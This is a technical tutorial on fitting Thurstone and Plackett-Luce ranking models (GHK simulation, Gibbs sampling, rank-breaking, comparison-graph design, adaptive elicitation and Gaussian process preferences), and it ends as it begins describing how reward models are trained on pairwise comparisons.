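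The probability of a ranking can be easy to compute even when its integral has no formula. *Efficient Computation of the Stochastic Behavior of Partial Sum Processes* (2017) notes that high-dimensional normal integrals are intractable in general, but that those for complete orderings are tractable for some correlation structures. If the noise is independent, a computer can work up from the bottom of the ranking. For a ranking of A above B above C, it finds the probability that C lies below each value on a grid, then the probability that B lies below that value and C lies below B, and so on. Each option requires one pass over the grid, so computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the ranking.

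*A Statistical Model with Qualitative Input* (2017) applies the same idea to noise with one shared factor and replaces the full integral with a series of two-dimensional integrals. A researcher can therefore often compute the likelihood accurately without simulation for complete rankings under Case V. Simulation is more useful when the correlations are less structured.

### Simulating one inequality at a time

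The standard simulator is GHK, named after John Geweke, Vassilis Hajivassiliou and Michael Keane. It expresses the differences between adjacent options through independent standard normal draws, one for each difference. For ABC these are

A − B = 0.5 + 1.414·η₁

B − C = 0.5 − 0.707·η₁ + 1.225·η₂

which have the means, variances and covariance that Case V requires. The simulator then proceeds as follows:

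1. Compute the probability that A − B is positive, which is 0.638.
2. Draw η₁ from the part of the normal distribution where A − B is positive, that is, above −0.354. Suppose the draw is 0.2.
3. Compute the probability that B − C is positive given this draw, which is Φ((0.5 − 0.141)/1.225) = 0.615.
4. Multiply the two probabilities, which gives 0.393.
5. Repeat with new draws and average the products.

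A draw of 1.2 for η₁ would give 0.248 instead, and the average over many draws approaches the true value of 0.337. *6. Multinomial probit*, the guide to the R package mlogit, uses the same steps when people choose a single option.

GHK gives a positive probability estimate on every draw, and the estimate varies smoothly with the utilities. The counting method described earlier, which draws complete sets of noise, is simpler, but its count changes in jumps as the utilities change, which makes it hard for an optimiser to find the direction that increases the likelihood. Any particular long ranking is also too rare to count reliably. Ten options with equal utilities have more than 3.6 million equally likely orders, so a thousand draws would almost certainly miss the one observed.

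With unrestricted correlations, each new inequality depends on all the earlier draws, so the computation needed for a complete draw grows with the square of the number of options. Under Case V, it grows in proportion to the number of options, because each adjacent difference depends only on the draw just before it.

*Computation of Gaussian orthant probabilities in high dimension* (2014) notes that the simulated probability is correct on average. Its logarithm, however, is too low on average. If the simulated values for ABC were 0.300 or 0.374 with equal chance, they would average 0.337, but their logarithms would average 0.006 less than the logarithm of 0.337. These errors accumulate over thousands of rankings, and because they are larger for some utilities than for others, they can move the peak of the log-likelihood.

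More draws reduce the bias. According to *Computationally Efficient Estimation of Large Probit Models* (2024), the number of draws must grow with the square root of the sample size for the estimates to be as good as exact maximum likelihood. Going from 1,000 rankings to 100,000 therefore takes ten times as many draws per ranking and about a thousand times as much computation overall. Long rankings also make the simulation noisier, because each product has many factors and a few unusually large products can dominate the average.

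### Sampling the hidden utilities

Gibbs sampling avoids the integral by treating the noisy utilities as additional unknowns. If we knew them, estimating the utilities would only require taking averages. The sampler fills them in with values that fit the observed ranking, then alternates between two kinds of update:

1. For each ranking, redraw one noisy utility at a time from its normal distribution, restricted to the range that the ranking allows. For ABC, A's value must be above B's, B's must lie between C's and A's, and C's must be below B's.
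2. Redraw each utility given the noisy ones. Under Case V with a very wide prior, A's utility comes from a normal distribution centred on the average of A's noisy utilities, with variance 1/n for n rankings.

After many rounds, we discard the early draws, and the rest represent the *posterior distribution*, which combines the prior with the data. Subtracting C's utility from the others in every round fixes the zero point. The middle 95% of the draws for A then gives an interval for A's utility with no further calculation, which is the method's main advantage.

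Johnson and Kuhn show how to fit Thurstonian models to rankings in JAGS, a free program that builds a sampler from a description of the model. They chose JAGS because it allows restrictions on variables with any joint distribution. WinBUGS, OpenBUGS and the equivalent SAS procedure require the restricted variables to be independent given the others, so they can't fit these models in general. The researcher supplies the rankings and any characteristics of the people or the options, and rarely has to change the model file.

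With independent noise, each round takes one draw per option per ranking, so a thousand rankings of ten options need 10,000 draws a round, which is quick. The number of rounds is the greater concern, because in a long ranking each value must stay in the narrow gap between its neighbours. It therefore changes little from one round to the next, and the sampler needs many more rounds to cover the posterior.

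If A wins every comparison, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of A's utility. Gibbs sampling with a wide prior still yields a posterior, but the upper end of A's range comes almost entirely from the prior. It is therefore worth checking which options beat which when using Gibbs sampling too.

### Monte Carlo expectation-maximisation

Azari Soufiani and colleagues use the hidden noisy utilities to find the maximum instead of the whole posterior. Their algorithm starts from a guess at the utilities and repeats two steps:

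1. Expectation: estimate the average noisy utility of each option in each ranking, given the ranking and the current utilities. This has no exact formula in general, so the algorithm simulates it.
2. Maximisation: set each option's utility to the mean of these averages over all the rankings.

For the ten rankings, we can start all utilities at zero. Three independent standard normal draws, sorted from highest to lowest, average 0.846, 0 and −0.846. A came first six times, second three times and last once, so its new utility is (6 × 0.846 − 0.846)/10 = 0.42. B stays at 0 and C moves to −0.42. Further rounds widen the gaps until they reach 0.64, the maximum likelihood estimate.

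Because the log-likelihood is concave, the algorithm approaches the global maximum if the simulation is accurate enough. Azari Soufiani and colleagues found the simulation error manageable in their experiments. They could also spread the work over many processors, since people's rankings are independent.

The computation in each round again grows with the number of rankings and their length, multiplied by the number of simulated values. Progress slows near the peak, where the simulation noise is about as large as the remaining steps. The method produces only estimates, so a researcher who wants standard errors has to compute them separately, for example by refitting the model to resampled rankings.

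### Breaking rankings into pairs

*Rank-breaking* turns each ranking into pairwise comparisons, so that every term of the likelihood is a simple probit again. Zhao and Xia combine it with *composite likelihood*, which multiplies the probabilities of these pairs as though they were independent:

1. For every pair of options, count how many rankings put each one above the other.
2. Choose the utilities that maximise the sum of each count times the logarithm of its pairwise probability.

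The composite likelihood is the mistaken likelihood from the earlier section, used deliberately because its maximum still approaches the true utilities as the number of rankings grows. Each pairwise probability is correct on its own, and maximising the composite likelihood fits them all to the observed counts. For the ten rankings, the estimated gap between neighbours is 0.65, compared with 0.64 from the full likelihood.

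Counting every pair takes time proportional to the number of rankings times the square of the number of options. After that, the time the fit takes does not depend on the number of rankings. Zhao and Xia also proved that, for Gaussian noise, the composite log-likelihood has exactly one maximum if comparisons link all the options, and that this maximum is finite under the earlier condition on splits.

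The standard errors need a correction, because the pairs from one ranking are not independent. In the running example with 100 rankings, the uncorrected formula gives a standard error of 0.155 for the gap between A and C, while the correct figure is 0.177. Zhao and Xia give a formula that allows for the dependence. Resampling whole rankings and refitting each time also works.

The full likelihood would also give a standard error of 0.177, so breaking the rankings into pairs loses less than 1% of the information about this gap. The loss may be larger for longer rankings or other utilities. It is also larger when the researcher estimates variances, because pair counts don't record how often an option came first or last.

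### Which pairs to keep

With Gaussian noise, using only the adjacent pairs in each ranking biases the estimates, even though those pairs determine the full order. In the running example, A beats B in 64% of all rankings, but in only 61% of those where the two are adjacent. C is more likely to fall between them when A is far ahead, so keeping only adjacent pairs removes many of A's clearest wins. However many rankings there are, the probit formula then gives gaps of 0.40 between A and B and 0.75 between A and C, instead of the true 0.5 and 1.

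Comparing only the winner with each of the others also fails. It gives 0.53 for the gap between A and B and 0.61 for the gap between B and C, although the true gaps are equal. The same selection works under Plackett-Luce, because the odds of one option rather than another coming first are the same as its odds of winning a direct comparison between the two. Zhao and Xia proved that, for Plackett-Luce, a breaking is consistent exactly when it compares the option in each position with all those below it and gives every comparison from that position the same weight.

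For Gaussian and some other symmetric noise, the only consistent choice is *uniform breaking*, which gives equal weight to every pair of positions. The proof relies on symmetric noise being reversible, so if another set of weights were consistent, its mirror image, with top and bottom exchanged, would be too. In one of the main cases for three options, adding the two sets and subtracting an equal weight from every pair leaves only the comparison between first and last place. Using that comparison alone is inconsistent because it counts only the rankings that place the two options first and last.

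Zhao and Xia tested uniform breaking on simulated Gaussian rankings of ten options. They drew the utilities at random between 0 and 5, gave each option's noise a variance of 1, and averaged the results over 50,000 trials. Their method had a smaller squared error and ran faster than the generalised method of moments, an earlier method based on the same kind of pairwise data. The comparison leaves out the full likelihood, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy uniform breaking loses with ten options. The utilities were also widely spread, and at the average distance of 1.67, the better of two options would win 88% of the time. The margin between the methods might be different for closer options.

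For complete rankings under Case V, uniform breaking is a good first fit because it is fast and its objective has a single maximum. The researcher can then use the grid calculation to check the fit against the full likelihood. Gibbs sampling is better when the noise is correlated or the researcher needs the full uncertainty.

### Fitting many options

Recent work has focused on larger problems, mostly with data that record only the chosen option. *SAUSS* (2026) shows how badly a standard GHK fit can scale when it also estimates correlations. With 2,000 observations per dataset, the program returned estimates for all 1,000 datasets with four options, 923 with eight and none with 16. The paper attributes some of the failures to the optimiser, and different starting values might have prevented them.

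Its alternative, stochastic approximation, adjusts the parameters in small steps using noisy but unbiased estimates of the slope of the log-likelihood. This avoids taking the logarithm of a simulated probability. With 20,000 observations, it was about as accurate as GHK and ran 7 times faster with four options and 14 times faster with eight, although its error for the correlations was somewhat larger.

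Gibbs sampling also slows down as options are added, because the restricted normal distributions have more dimensions. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) avoid sampling from those distributions by training a neural network to propose the hidden utilities (*Scalable Variational Inference for Multinomial Probit Models under Large Choice Sets*). Their method fitted a million choices among 20 options in about 28 minutes, roughly 36 times faster than the previous best method of its kind. But it gives a single estimate of each parameter instead of a posterior, so researchers must refit the model to resampled data to measure uncertainty.

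A much larger speedup is possible when the correlations have a simple structure. Cotton (2026), in *Scalable Inversion of Contests with Correlated Performances, Including Softmax and Multinomial Probit*, assumes that a few shared factors cause all the correlation. Once the factors are fixed, the remaining noise is independent, so the method can calculate once how likely all the options are to fall below each possible winning value and reuse the result for every option. GHK needs a separate calculation for each option. It took 51 seconds to compute the first-place probabilities of 1,000 options with 1,000 draws, while Cotton's method took 29 seconds for a million options with one shared factor.

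Finding the utilities that reproduce a given set of first-place probabilities took about 20 minutes at the same scale. The calculation assumes the researcher already knows the correlations, and it covers only first places, not complete rankings. Cotton still recommends GHK for correlations that a few factors can't describe.

A fast fit isn't necessarily accurate when each new option adds another utility to estimate. Standard theory assumes that the number of unknowns stays fixed as the data grow, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* points out that this theory doesn't directly apply when both grow. For the Bradley–Terry model, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) proved in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that the largest error among the estimated utilities still shrinks to zero under a broad range of comparison designs.

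For Thurstone's model, *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* proves a similar result for a simpler estimator. The estimator chooses utilities that make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Under Bradley-Terry this is the same as maximum likelihood, but under Gaussian noise it differs slightly and is easier to compute. The proof requires much denser comparisons than the simulations used. In simulations with 200 options and about 16% of pairs compared, the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true utility gap about 94% of the time.

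The same paper fitted the model to the 2018 regular season of the National Football League, in which 32 teams played 16 games each. The Pittsburgh Steelers won nine games and the Indianapolis Colts won ten, but the Steelers received a higher utility because the model accounts for the strength of each team's opponents. The utilities were 1.34 and 1.24, each with a standard error of about 0.5 relative to the weakest team, so a whole season was far too little data to tell which team was better.

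## Deciding which comparisons to collect

The precision of the utilities depends mainly on how many judgements the researcher collects and which options people compare. A better method of fitting the model would not have separated the Steelers from the Colts.

### What a ranking is worth in separate comparisons

A complete ranking of ten options orders 45 pairs, but it gives much less information than 45 separate comparisons because the pairs share noise. In the running example, 100 rankings gave a standard error of 0.177 for the gap between A and C. Comparing each of the three pairs 100 times, with independent noise each time, lowers it to 0.155. About 230 separate comparisons would match the 100 rankings, so each ranking is worth about 2.3 comparisons instead of 3.

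Longer lists lose more information. The table assumes Case V and options of equal utility, and shows how many separate comparisons would estimate the utility gaps as precisely as one answer about a larger set.

| Options in the set | Pairs ordered by a full ranking | Worth of a full ranking | Worth of a first choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
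| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 45 | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 190 | 27.8 | 5.8 |

The number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length, but each extra option adds only about 1.5 comparisons' worth of information.

Whether to collect long rankings or separate pairs depends on what takes the time. Ranking ten essays provides as much information as comparing 12 separate pairs, but the person reads ten texts instead of 24. With photographs or single words, most of the effort goes into comparing. Sorting ten items takes at least about 22 comparisons on average, and 22 separate pairs would provide nearly twice as much information as the ranking.

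Asking people only for their favourite is quick but discards much of the information in a full ranking. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, simulated people choosing among five options with Gumbel noise. Complete rankings from 100 people gave estimates about as precise as first choices from 300. The advantage is smaller under Gaussian noise, closer to two to one by the figures in the table.

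*Best-worst scaling* is a compromise in which people see a few options and pick only the best and the worst. With four options, this orders five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. Under the same assumptions as the table, the answer is worth 3.3 comparisons, against 3.6 for the full ranking. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) used this method to measure how closely pairs of sentences are related in meaning. It cites earlier experiments as evidence that reliable scores need about twice as many four-item sets as items, so each item appears in about eight sets.

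Short rankings also work when a set of options is too large for anyone to rank in full. *Joint Learning from Heterogeneous Rank Data* (2024) analyses tricot trials, an agricultural design in which each participant ranks three options drawn at random from a larger set.

### The comparison graph

Short rankings yield a common scale only if they overlap. The *comparison graph* has a point for each option and a link between any two options that people have compared. A link has more weight the more often people have compared its two options.

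Suppose people compare twenty options in two groups of ten, thoroughly within each group but only four times between the groups. If the options are about equal in utility, the estimated utility difference between any option in one group and any option in the other has a standard error of at least 0.89. Thousands more comparisons within the groups would not lower that minimum.

Leaving out distant pairs can also weaken connections. With 300 comparisons split equally among the three pairs of the running example, the standard error of the estimated gap between A and C is 0.155. If the researcher instead uses 150 on A and B and 150 on B and C, it rises to 0.21, because the errors of the two smaller gaps add up. The estimate of the gap between A and B is hardly affected.

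Vojnovic and Yun (2016), in *Parameter Estimation for Generalized Thurstone Choice Models*, proved a bound that expresses this in general. For n options and m pairwise comparisons, the average squared error of the maximum likelihood utilities is, with probability at least 1 − 2/n, no more than

c² · n(ln n + 2) / (λ² · m)

Here λ is the *Fiedler value*, which measures how well connected the graph is. It is n/(4m) times the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. Each diagonal entry of the matrix is the total number of comparisons involving one option, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between two options. λ is zero if the graph is disconnected, and close to 0.5 if there are many options and people compare every pair equally often.

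The bound grows only slightly faster than the number of options. Doubling the options from 100 to 200 takes about 2.2 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee, although the number of possible pairs quadruples. A researcher can therefore leave out most pairs if the rest connect the options well.

The constant c depends on the noise distribution and on how widely the utilities are spread. For the Bradley-Terry model with utilities between −b and b, c is e^(2b) + 1, which is 8.4 for b = 1 and 55.6 for b = 2. Pairs with very different utilities provide little information because nearly everyone gives the same answer. Under Case V, a comparison of options one unit apart provides 83% as much information about their gap as a comparison of equal options. This falls to 47% at two units and 17% at three.

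The bound is better for choosing between designs than for predicting the error. Dropping the pair A and C halves the Fiedler value, from 0.75 to 0.375, which quadruples the bound, but the actual variance of the estimated gap between A and C rises by only about 80%.

Vojnovic and Yun also calculated the Fiedler value for real schedules. English Premier League football, in which every team plays every other twice, reached about 0.5 by the end of the 2014–15 season. NBA basketball, in which teams meet some opponents more often than others, reached 0.375. On two crowdsourcing sites where people chose which contests to enter, the graph tended to become less well connected as more people were included. The same problem is likely when researchers let participants choose what to compare.

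Connecting the graph and comparing close options are partly conflicting aims. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) found that incomplete designs perform well if people compare neighbours on the scale, and that large differences within a pair harm the results. But comparing only neighbours makes the design a chain, and errors accumulate from one end to the other. If two options are two units apart, comparing them directly twice gives more than twice as much information about their gap as comparing each once with an option halfway between. Collecting mostly close pairs and some moderately distant ones would serve both aims.

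### Larger sets and the shape of the noise

When people pick the best of three or more options, the benefit of a larger set depends on the noise distribution. Vojnovic and Yun derive a factor that multiplies the error bound when sets are drawn at random and are all the same size. The table gives this factor relative to its value for pairs, for the same number of answers.

| Set size | Gumbel noise | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
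|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Uniform noise has an upper limit. In a large set of similar options, several draws fall close to that limit, so a small advantage in utility often decides which option wins. Gumbel noise has a long upper tail, so one very high draw can decide the choice however large the set is. Simulations with ten equal options and 100 choices confirmed both patterns.

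Under Gaussian noise, the factor in the error that depends on set size more than halves between three options and ten. Vojnovic and Yun conclude that for all the popular models the error hardly depends on set size beyond three. For Gaussian noise, this describes the slow improvement in very large sets but is misleading at sizes people can manage.

### Choosing the next question

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that a comparison's usefulness depends heavily on which items the researcher pairs, and that many early pairings are unhelpful when nothing is known about the items. It proposes combining comparisons with ratings.

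Adaptive questioning uses the answers so far to choose the next question. A common rule is to pick the question with the highest *expected information gain*. For each possible question, the researcher predicts how likely each answer is, works out how much that answer would reduce the uncertainty about the utilities, and averages the reductions, weighted by the answers' probabilities.

Suppose people have compared A with B twenty times and B with C twenty times, but never A with C. One more comparison of A and B would increase the determinant of the information matrix, a standard measure of overall precision, by 5%. A first comparison of A and C would increase it by 9%, because the gap between their utilities is less well known, even though the answer is easier to predict. If two options are already known to have equal utility, comparing them again is like tossing a coin, so an unpredictable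 answer alone does not make a comparison worth collecting.

Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013), in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, applied the idea to choosing whom to ask. In their model, utilities depend partly on characteristics of the person, such as age. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Fit the model to the rankings collected so far.
2. Compute how precisely the data determine its parameters.
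3. Predict how much a full ranking from each available person would improve a chosen measure of precision.
4. Ask the person with the highest predicted improvement, and add the ranking to the data.

They compared three measures. D-optimality maximises the determinant, and E-optimality maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, which improves whatever the data determine worst. Their own measure takes the ratio of the estimated gap to its standard error for every pair and maximises the smallest one. (Their printed formula for the standard error adds twice the covariance of the two utilities, but the variance of a difference requires subtracting it.)

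In simulations with small differences between the options' shared utilities, no measure was clearly best at recovering the group's ranking. With larger differences and less noise, E-optimality did best, followed by the new measure, random selection and D-optimality, but few of the differences between measures were significant even at the 90% level. None were significant on the sushi rankings. D-optimality's poor results suggest that reducing overall uncertainty does not necessarily recover the right order. These experiments give little reason to expect that choosing respondents adaptively would greatly reduce the data needed.

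*Fullrank* (Niederman, 2025) describes a small program that chooses pairs for one person to compare. It uses Thurstone's model with noise of standard deviation 1 on each difference and a standard normal prior for each utility. Suppose the list is A, B and C, and the user first prefers A to B. The posterior mean utilities are then 0.46 for A, −0.46 for B and 0 for C. Under the model, the user would choose A over B again with probability 73%, but A over C with probability only 61%, so the answer to a question involving C is less certain.

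The posterior is a unified skew-normal distribution, so the program can draw exact samples by adding a normal draw to a transformed truncated normal one. It can use these samples to estimate, for instance, the probability that A is the best item. A draw takes a few milliseconds with up to about 100 comparisons and 50 milliseconds with about 200, so the program is probably unsuitable for lists of many hundreds of items. To choose the next pair quickly, it uses a shortcut based on the skewness of the posterior. Niederman reports that this shortcut works well in practice but is unproven, and that it fails for some priors.

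The best rule for choosing pairs may depend on how noisy the judgements are. In simulations, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*) found that choosing the pair with the most uncertain preference recovered rankings best at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, choosing the pair expected to leave the items best separated after one more comparison gave better rankings.

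Adaptive pairing can also make results look more reliable than they are. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite Tom Bramley's warning that it inflates the reliability statistics used in educational assessment. An essay that wins early by luck is then compared mostly with other winners, so there are few easy comparisons that could reveal the mistake. The likelihood needs no correction, because the choice of pair depends only on earlier answers. However, reliability formulas that assume a fixed design do not apply.

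### Are lower ranks less reliable?

Long rankings would be worth even less if people took less care over the lower places. Econometricians have suspected this since Chapman and Staelin (1982). To test it, they fit the Plackett-Luce model to first choices only, then add the second choices, then the third. If the model is right, the estimates should stay the same apart from sampling error. In practice, as Hausman and Ruud reported in 1987, adding ranks often shrinks the estimates towards zero. More noise makes estimated utilities smaller, so the usual explanation was that people find it harder to order the options they like less.

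Yoo (2012), in *The perceived unreliability of rank-ordered data*, offered another explanation, that the noise model is wrong. In the running example with Gaussian noise, B comes first twice as often as C. Plackett-Luce therefore predicts that B will beat C in two thirds of the rankings that A wins, but the true figure is 61%. This makes the second choice look noisier than the first, although one set of noisy utilities produced the whole ranking.

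Yan and Yoo simulated people who ranked three options consistently. The options' utilities were 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and the noise was Gaussian with the same variance as standard Gumbel noise. Given unlimited data, Plackett-Luce estimates the first two utilities as 2.33 and 1.30 from first choices, but as 1.97 and 0.95 from full rankings. In samples of 500 people, a standard test for inconsistent ranking gave a positive result 78% of the time instead of the expected 5%. A model with a separate noise level for each rank also made the second choice appear about 50% noisier than the first.

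The natural check is to fit a Gaussian model to real rankings, as Nair, Bhat and colleagues (2019) did for two surveys in *On the use of probit based models for ranking data analysis*. In the first survey, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. The researchers found significantly more noise at several of the lower ranks with the Plackett-Luce model, but no significant change with the Gaussian model. They took this as strong evidence against careless ranking, but the Gaussian estimates still suggested more noise at lower ranks, and 91 students may be too few to detect it.

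The second survey had 903 responses from minibus operators in Hong Kong, who ranked four hypothetical buses. Here the extra noise was significant even in the Gaussian model, though much smaller than in Plackett-Luce. Respondents therefore do seem to take less care with lower ranks, but the older studies probably overstated this effect. The Gaussian model can also mislead. When Nair and colleagues simulated Gumbel noise, the model's estimates grew with ranking depth instead of shrinking.

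A method that assumes no particular noise distribution would give a cleaner test. *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) requires only that the better of two options is more likely to rank higher. This makes the estimates less precise. The error of the basic estimator shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many people. A smoothed version converges faster under stronger assumptions.

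People may also make more errors in the middle of a list. *Stability of Ranking-dependent Pair-wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) cites experiments by Stevens and Galanter in which people judged lengths, durations and areas, and made their largest errors near the middle of the range. Those people gave estimates on a scale, where the ends limit how large an error can be, so the result may not apply to rankings. It does fit the experience that favourites and dislikes are easier to name than the options in between.

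Careless answers distort the estimated utilities more than their order. In a moderate-noise simulation by Jayasinghe and colleagues, replacing 30% of answers with random ones had little effect on the recovered ranking. In the running example, the same replacement would lower the share preferring A to B from 64% to 60% and shrink the estimated utility gap from 0.5 to 0.35.

### Planning the questions

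For long texts, lists of three to five options are a sensible default because they save reading time and contain few low ranks. If a longer list is needed, the researcher can fit a Gaussian model separately to the top ranks and to the full rankings. If the results differ greatly, that is a reason to rely on the top ranks, whatever the cause. For short items, separate pairs make better use of annotators' time.

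Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 educational datasets in which about ten comparisons per item were generally enough for a reliable scale. That is enough to order essays of very different quality, but not enough to measure small differences in utility. When items have similar utilities, ten comparisons per item leave a standard error of about 0.8 on the difference between two items' utilities, and reducing it to 0.2 takes nearly 160 comparisons per item.

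The first sets should be random, with every option appearing about equally often, so that the graph is connected before any adaptive rule is used. Asking some random questions afterwards protects against early mistakes. The convergence proof by Jayasinghe and colleagues also relies on such questions.

Repeating questions shows how consistent people are, but it is an inefficient way to estimate a group's average utilities. If stable differences between people make up 0.64 of a total variance of 1, as in the earlier group example, a second answer from the same person about two evenly matched options adds about 0.4 times as much information about the group average as an answer from someone new. A hundred repeated pairs in the whole study are enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within about nine percentage points. The repeats should come well after the original questions, so that people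 judge again instead of remembering their first answers.

The order on the screen should be random too. Suppose the option shown first gains 0.2 in utility from its position. If A's utility is 0.5 higher than B's and A always appears first, the estimated gap will be 0.7, and more data will not reveal the error. If each appears first half the time, the estimate is 0.495. For rankings, the researcher should randomize the starting order of the list and record it so that the model can include an effect of position.

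## Predicting utilities for new options

The methods so far estimate a separate utility for each option, so an option that nobody has judged gets no estimate. To score new options, researchers treat utility as a function of an option's features and fit that function to the comparisons. The likelihood of the comparisons given the utilities stays the same.

Suppose A, B and C are holiday destinations with 10, 8 and 6 hours of sunshine a day, and each extra hour adds the same amount w to the utility. If C's utility is set to 0, B's is 2w and A's is 4w. Maximising the likelihood of the ten rankings used earlier gives w = 0.32, which reproduces the earlier estimates of 0.64 for B and 1.29 for A. A new destination with 9 hours of sunshine then gets three quarters of A's utility, or 0.97, although nobody has ranked it.

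The function also reduces the number of unknowns. If twenty features describe ten thousand essays, we estimate twenty weights instead of nearly ten thousand utilities, and every comparison helps to estimate those weights. But more data won't correct a function that has the wrong shape. For example, a straight line can't describe the preferences of people who like sunshine only up to a point.

The features can describe the situation instead of the options. Benavoli and Azzimonti give the example of predicting from a traveller's age, education and occupation whether they will prefer the car, train, bus or bicycle. The list of options is fixed, and each option has its own utility function.

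### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. The researcher doesn't choose a formula such as a straight line, but specifies how strongly the utilities of two options should be related before seeing any data, given how similar the options are. The utilities of any finite list of options then have a joint normal distribution. The rule that turns similarity into covariance is the *kernel*, and a common one is

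k(x, x′) = v · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here v is the prior variance of each utility, and the lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between two utilities falls as the options get further apart. If the options are room temperatures and ℓ is 1.5 degrees, the correlation is 0.80 for temperatures one degree apart, 0.41 at two degrees and almost zero at five.

Suppose each utility has a prior variance of 1, each judgement adds noise with standard deviation 1, and a person says once that they prefer 20 degrees to 10. The model then predicts their next answers as follows.

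| Next comparison | Probability that the warmer one wins |
|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 67% |
| 21 against 10 | 65% |
| 15 against 10 | 58% |

The person has never judged 21 degrees, but their choice of 20 over 10 raises the predicted utility of 21 almost as much as that of 20, because the two temperatures are so similar. The choice barely changes the estimate for 15, which is favoured over 10 only because the estimate for 10 fell.

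Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined this prior with Thurstone's model for pairs. Their likelihood is the Case V probit formula. The fitting has four steps:

1. For a given kernel and noise level, find the most probable utilities of the options in the data. They proved that this problem is convex, so a program can't stop at a lesser peak.
2. Approximate the posterior by a normal distribution centred on that peak with the same curvature there. This is the *Laplace approximation*.
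3. Choose the lengthscale and noise level that make the observed answers most probable, averaged over all the functions the prior allows.
4. Estimate a new option's utility as a weighted sum of its kernel values with the options in the data.

The probability that a new option r beats another option s is then

P(r beats s) = Φ( (m_r − m_s) / √(2σ² + V) )

where m_r and m_s are the estimated utilities, σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each option, and V is the remaining uncertainty about the difference in utility, expressed as a variance. Collecting more comparisons reduces V but leaves 2σ² alone, because people remain inconsistent however well we know their utilities.

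Computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct options, which is manageable for a few thousand. Approximations extend the method to larger sets. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses the same model to find the language model that suits a particular user, and *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses it to search for the best option by asking for comparisons.

The Laplace approximation is the weakest step. When a person prefers 20 degrees to 10, a large utility gap in favour of 10 becomes very unlikely, but a large gap in favour of 20 remains possible, so the true posterior is skewed. The approximation is symmetric and cannot capture this skew. Benavoli and Azzimonti avoid this by sampling from the exact posterior, which belongs to the skew-normal family that the Fullrank program also uses.

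One test of the approach used a simulated person whose utility for room temperature had three separate peaks, for exercising, working and relaxing. The person compared 19 pairs of whole-degree temperatures and made two errors. None of the pairs included 18 degrees, and the model's prediction of whether the person would prefer 20 degrees to 18 was uncertain. With 40 comparisons, which still did not include that pair, the model gave a probability close to 1 that the person would prefer 20. A linear function of temperature could not have fitted these preferences, because it can only make the hottest or the coldest room the best.

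*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2022) objects to the assumption that one utility function can rank every option. It models each pair directly, which allows a person to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even without noise. Benavoli and Azzimonti reply that modelling the causes of apparent inconsistency, such as noise or conflicting goals, is more informative and more accurate. In one of their simulations, a utility-based model predicted unseen pairs better than two general-purpose classifiers, one of them a neural network. It also never broke transitivity, whereas the classifiers sometimes did. This advantage depends on the person having a utility function, so it's worth checking for persistent cycles in their preferences before relying on such a model.

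### Rankings that depend on the situation

For full rankings, Benavoli and Azzimonti give each option its own Gaussian process over the features of the situation and use the Thurstone ranking likelihood from earlier. In the dessert example, the feature is the day of the year. A simulated person has separate utility curves for brownie, fruit cake and ice cream, and ranks all three on 50 randomly chosen days.

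The estimated curves put the desserts in the correct order on every day of the year, including the days without data. For day 90, the predicted preference for fruit cake over brownie was almost certain, but the preference between brownie and ice cream was unclear. A Plackett-Luce version fitted to the same rankings also recovered the order of the curves, and its most probable ranking at about the same date was fruit cake, ice cream, brownie. The simulation shows that 50 rankings can be enough when tastes change smoothly, but it doesn't test whether real tastes change that way.

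These predictions depend on the differences between curves, so uncertainty should be reported for those differences too. Rankings don't determine a zero point, so they contain no information about the average of the three curves. If the curves have identical priors, the standard deviation of a single dessert's utility cannot fall below 58% of its prior value, however many rankings the person gives. The intervals for two desserts can therefore overlap widely even when the predicted preference between them is nearly certain.

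Benavoli and Azzimonti also describe a version for separate pairwise comparisons, which they trace to Chu and Ghahramani. They warn against fitting it to pairs taken from one ranking. Suppose the person ranks brownie first, fruit cake second and ice cream third. The paired model draws fruit cake's noise twice, once for each comparison, so the two results don't imply that brownie beat ice cream on that day.

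As the section on fitting explained, using all the pairs from each ranking still gives the right utilities with enough data, but it overstates the precision. This overstatement matters more for a Gaussian process, because the balance between the data and the prior determines how closely the curve follows each answer. A ranking of ten similar options contains about as much information as 12.4 separate comparisons, but the paired model would count it as 45. Its intervals would be roughly half as wide as they should be, and its curve would follow the noise of individual days. The ranking likelihood avoids this. If it is too slow, giving each pair a weight of 12.4/45 would at least correct the overall amount of evidence.

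### How reward models use rankings

A reward model for an AI system is also a utility function of features. Its input is a user's prompt and a possible response. A language model turns this text into a long list of numbers, which are the features, and a final linear layer combines them into one score. The researcher trains the language model and the final layer together, so the features are also learned from the comparisons.

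Training usually minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives as the standard method. For a pair in which a person chose one response over another, the loss is

−ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) )

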